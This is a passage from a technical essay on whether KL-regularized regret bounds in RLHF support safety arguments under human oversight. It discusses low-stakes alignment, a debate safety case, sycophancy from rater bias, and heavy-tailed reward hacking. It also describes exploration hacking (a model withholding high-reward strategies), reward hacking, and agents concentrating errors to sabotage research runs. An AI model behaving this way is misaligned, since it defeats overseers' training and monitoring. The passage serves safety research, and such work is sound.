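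Training in several rounds can make the bounds easier to use. Wang and colleagues' factor of e^(2η) for greedy learning is about 2 × 10^17 at η = 20. Twenty rounds at η = 1 reach the same final target with a factor of about 7.4 per round. However, the errors compound, and every round has to meet the strict tolerance.

*ATLAS* (2026) studies an evolving reference when the problem changes over time. It splits each round's regret into a bias (the gap between the best policy and the current regularized optimum) and a learning error (the gap between that optimum and the learner's policy). It measures both in plain reward, and its bound on the learning error is proportional to the error in the estimated parameters rather than to the square of that error, so the analysis lacks the quadratic relationship behind logarithmic regret.

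Once the reference moves, the penalty also stops measuring distance from the original model. In the running example with η = 5, the second round ends 1.70 nats from its own reference but 5.94 nats from the original model. The fourth round moves the policy by only 0.004 nats, so it incurs almost no penalty, but the policy is then 6.90 nats from the original model. If the reward is slightly wrong, nothing in the later objectives pulls the policy back toward the original model. A developer who wants to stay near it has to limit the number of resets or measure the distance separately.

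## What would such a bound promise under human oversight?

If people keep rating a model's decisions after release and retraining it on those ratings, a regret bound limits the total loss from its mistakes. *Low stakes alignment* (Paul Christiano, 2021) builds a safety argument on this idea. The argument applies when any small set of decisions has little effect, so that only average behaviour over a long period matters. In particular, AI systems must be unable to seize resources or corrupt the training process before people can collect new data and retrain them.

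### The low-stakes argument

Suppose a system makes T decisions. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if it outputs y at step t and behaves as intended at every later step. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change this utility, and let k be the number of decisions that pass before training takes account of new data. Christiano's goal is for the system's total utility to be within order ρk√T of an aligned model's.

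Regret measures the harm because it equals the gap between a run in which the aligned model makes every decision and one in which the real system does. If we start with the aligned model's run and swap in the real system's decisions one at a time, in order, swapping decision t loses U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t), where y*_t is the aligned model's output and y_t is the real system's. These losses add up to the whole gap, which is the system's regret against the aligned model. If the loss function is convex, online gradient descent keeps this regret to order ρk√T. The system may do badly for a while when its inputs change, but the regret already includes those losses.

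The last step is not proven for neural networks, because their losses are not convex. Christiano replies that if gradient descent misses the best model, this hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, and that the fair benchmark is the best model training can find. The argument also doesn't rule out disaster, because even if safeguards break every large change into thousands of small steps, things could gradually go wrong if people can't understand the steps.

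### Online training in a debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a slightly superhuman research agent inside an AI company. In this plan, two AI debaters argue over an answer, a simulated human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the debaters accordingly. The agent then works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. Debates continue on every answer and action, and the developers retrain the model every k steps.

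The regret bound for debate training is of order ρk√T + ρε′T, where ε′ is the share of answers still wrong after training converges. For T = 1 million decisions, k = 1 and ε′ = 1%, the two terms are 1,000ρ and 10,000ρ, so replacing √T with log T would shrink only the smaller term.

Debate training can fail if a model avoids strategies that would earn high reward, because training then never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. Their argument requires exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get robust ones. One idea is to train one debater further while its opponent stays fixed. If the opponent was already playing its best, its reward should not fall much.

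Low KL-regularized regret would not provide this evidence. The theorems assume that the learner samples from the closed-form policy, which rules out a model that deliberately withholds good responses. A learner can also ignore a high-reward response that π_ref almost never gives and still have almost no regret.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment researchers for mostly using safety cases to justify finished systems, whereas safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. A regret bound has the same weakness, because it limits total loss without identifying the hazards that cause it.

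### A million decisions

To use a KL-regularized bound in Christiano's argument, we must replace the aligned model with π* and the utility U_t with the reward R. Raters would then have to score a decision's later consequences, and Christiano notes that some of these may not be known for years. The bandit model also draws every prompt from one fixed distribution, which leaves out the changes that continued training is supposed to handle. The KL-UCB proof could probably allow for changing prompts, because the eluder dimension covers any sequence of them. Wang and colleagues' greedy argument would need more work, because it assumes that earlier rounds covered similar prompts.

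Suppose all these assumptions hold and the system faces the running example a million times. Leaving out constants, and measuring loss in units of ρ, Ji and colleagues' single-prompt bound of ηK log² T gives these totals:

| η | KL-regularized regret, at most | Reward that π* itself gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,800 | 820,000 |
| 10 | 7,600 | 84,000 |
| 20 | 15,000 | 210 |

At η = 5, the learning loss is 0.4% of the maximum possible reward, and π* falls short of that maximum by 82%. Longer training cannot reduce the 82% shortfall.

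For comparison, the ordinary √(KT) rate, which measures plain reward against the best response, is 2,000 here. The logarithmic bound falls below it only over longer runs. At η = 5 and a billion decisions, the logarithmic bound is about 8,600 and the √(KT) rate is about 63,000.

Adding the two columns does not quite give the total reward lost, because in KL-regularized regret, the smaller KL penalty from staying closer to π_ref than π* does can offset a loss of reward. In the earlier case where the learner estimates D's reward as 0.9 instead of 1, J falls by only 0.0018, but expected reward falls twenty times as much, from 0.180 to 0.144.

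Pinsker's inequality limits the discrepancy. If a policy's J is L below that of π*, its expected reward is within √(ηL/2) of π*'s. Over a million decisions with a total regret of 3,800, the reward lost relative to π* could be as high as about 98,000. This limit grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, even though the regret grows only logarithmically. The logarithmic rate carries over to total harm only if distance from π_ref is itself harmful.

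### When raters are systematically wrong

Systematic rating errors don't average out over many decisions the way random ones do. Suppose the raters' average score differs from the intended reward by δ(a) on response a. If the raters' reward belongs to the learner's class, every theorem still holds for that reward, and the learner converges to the policy optimal under it. For small errors, the squared-error lemma then gives a loss under the intended reward of about (η/2) Var(δ) per decision, which doesn't shrink as ratings accumulate.

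For example, suppose response C contains a subtle mistake and has an intended reward of 0, but raters miss the mistake and rate the response 0.5. At η = 5, the learner ends up giving C 7.8% of the time instead of 0.7%. The resulting loss is 0.024 per decision, or 24,000 over a million decisions, about six times the learning loss in the table. The regret calculated from the ratings would not include this loss.

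The linear term ηTζ² that Hong and colleagues obtain arises for a different reason: their reward class is too simple to represent the true reward. A richer class would fix that error, but if the rater is biased, it would only reproduce the bias more accurately. Their algorithm also has to be given ζ, the size of the error, or try several values.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is a likely case of rater bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies a model with unlimited preference data and exact KL-regularized optimization, and concludes that the bias comes from the preferences rather than from a failure to model them. In the closed-form solution, as η rises from zero, the average of any trait A(a) under the policy changes at a rate equal to the covariance between A and the learned reward. At η = 0 this is the covariance under π_ref, and it determines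 the direction of the drift, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes in summarizing the sycophancy result. If agreeable responses from the reference policy score higher on average than other responses, training makes them more common. A stronger penalty slows this change but does not reverse it.

Better feedback is the main remedy. With a reliable detector of agreement, developers can penalize sycophancy directly, though they may lose other benefits of training on preferences. Buhl and colleagues propose measuring judges' errors in trial debates on questions with known answers, but warn that the results may not apply to questions nobody can check. A reader who later reviewed Christiano's essay argues that existing techniques have already mostly solved the low-stakes problem. This claim is hard to reconcile with sycophancy, which can persist even with unlimited data when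 raters prefer it.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers often rely on the KL penalty to limit the damage from a faulty reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely. Suppose the learned reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. If U is heavy-tailed under the reference policy π_ref, meaning that its tail probability falls more slowly than any exponential, there are policies with arbitrarily high average U and arbitrarily small KL divergence from π_ref. When V is light-tailed and the heavy tail comes from the error, such policies may be no more useful than π_ref.

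The proof uses a policy that shifts a little probability to extreme scores. To raise the average by about c, the policy gives scores above t a total probability of c/t. If these scores originally had probability q, the KL divergence is about (c/t) log(1/q). For an exponential tail, log(1/q) grows in proportion to t, so the divergence stays near a constant. For a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero. Suppose a score exceeds t with probability 1/t², and take c = 10 and t = one million. The policy then produces extreme scores once in 100,000 responses, which raises the average by at least 10 with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015 nats.

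The regret theorems assume rewards between 0 and 1, which excludes heavy-tailed rewards. Some such assumption is necessary because with a heavy-tailed reward, the normalizing sum Z is infinite for every η and the regularized optimum π* does not exist. Hong and colleagues leave heavy-tailed errors to future work.

Kwa and colleagues also offer reasons to think the danger is limited. The harmful policies are one family of high-scoring policies, and training may not find them. They tested two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for adversarial text and found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best result 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

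Light tails alone are not enough for safety, however. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty makes true utility grow without limit when X and V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit. But in practice, optimizing small reward models often lowers true quality, and they suspect this is because error and quality are related. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre responses have any error. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses with large errors.

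Developers can also clip rewards to a fixed range, but this may distort the goal. A trading agent with clipped profits would have no reason to prefer a moderate loss to a huge one if both fall below the range.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large likelihood ratios more heavily because it averages a power α of the ratio before taking a logarithm. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 4.6 nats, while the KL divergence is 0.00015. They prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence bounds the rise in the learned reward for tails that fall like exp(−t^θ), including the heavy-tailed case θ < 1. This bound does not show that the responses are any better.

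They also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a reward they had made heavy-tailed by raising its scores to a power while keeping their order. With the KL penalty, a stronger reward model's rating of the responses rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from π_ref. With higher-order Rényi penalties, that rating stayed better aligned with the training reward. They kept the penalty coefficient at 1, and Rényi divergence never decreases as its order α rises, so part of that advantage may come from a stronger penalty.

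### Staying close to a base model

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the automatic limit on likelihood ratios holds even if the feedback is bad, so a behaviour with probability p under π_ref has probability at most pe^η after training. If p is one in a million and η = 5, the behaviour appears at most about 148 times per million decisions on average. At η = 50, a common value in practice, the limit for the same behaviour is above 1, so it rules nothing out.

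A limit on the KL divergence alone gives a weaker guarantee. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that such a limit keeps the probability of reward hacking low only if the divergence and the reference policy's hacking probability are both small. At a divergence of one nat, a hack that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy can have a probability of 9.5% under the trained policy.

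Both limits are relative to the base model, which only imitates the people whose behaviour developers trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why this matters. Suppose people never take some harmful action, but the base model gives it a probability of 1%. This error adds only 0.01 nats to the base model's training loss. A policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the base model, but an infinite divergence from the human behaviour. Even at η = 5, a reward that favours only this action raises its probability to 60%.

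Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that imitates people, there is a slightly longer one that does the same until some unprecedented event and then maximizes reward. The two have made identical predictions so far, so the imitator must keep giving the second some weight. A reward-maximizing agent can switch to that behaviour with a one-time KL increase of roughly the length of the extra code needed to describe the event and the goal. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

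Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. Their agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation. It learned to say nothing, which led the student to reply with silence, and the sentiment model scored silence as neutral. Most of the KL divergence accrued in the first few turns, after which continued silence added little. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching above that of the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations, so a low KL per token gives little assurance against this behavior.

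The experiment shows an agent exploiting a simple pattern while keeping its KL divergence from the base model low, but it doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing plans are simple. The theorem also concerns an idealized learner that nobody can build. A KL limit is still safer than some alternatives, such as a limit on total variation distance, which would let a policy do things that are impossible under the base model.

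A reader in a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected more broadly that closeness to human behaviour stops being useful when we want an AI to do what people can't. In another reply, a commenter argued that rewards extend to new situations better than imitation does, since we can recognize a cure for malaria even if we would never have thought of the steps. That is a good reason to allow unfamiliar methods, but allowing them makes safety depend on the reward again.

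Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people assigns to it, and uses the remaining probability to ask for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, staying close to this policy means staying at least as close to the people. No one yet knows how to compute this policy efficiently.

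*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead steers training toward policies where the learned reward is more likely to be accurate. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* notes that the theory behind this method assumes continuous actions and a particular kind of random policy, so it gives no general guarantee for text.

### When one decision can do great harm

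Even with perfect feedback, a bound on total regret does not limit how errors are distributed. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in each run, 1% of its actions are bad, and five bad actions in the same run are enough to sabotage a research project. If errors are independent, about 0.3% of runs contain five or more. If the agent concentrates its errors, it can sabotage 20% of runs with the same average error rate. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that each error does the worst possible damage, and they isolate runs so that errors cannot accumulate.

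Exploration adds another risk. KL-UCB deliberately tries uncertain responses, which is reasonable only if a single trial is affordable. What the bounds promise therefore depends on both the stakes and the feedback:

| Stakes | Feedback | What the theory still limits |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Sound | Total loss relative to π*, but not the shortfall of π* itself |
| Low | Systematically wrong | Loss by the raters' standard, while loss by the intended standard can grow with every decision |
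| High | Sound | Average loss, but not the chance of one disastrous error |
| High | Systematically wrong | How much more often than π_ref the model does something, if the penalty is strong |

For high-stakes decisions, Buhl and colleagues suggest applying a process like online training to candidate actions before the system takes any of them. Generating many candidates could reduce the remaining error. They expect this to help keep the error rate low during deployment, but they don't expect it to be enough when a few errors could cause a catastrophe.
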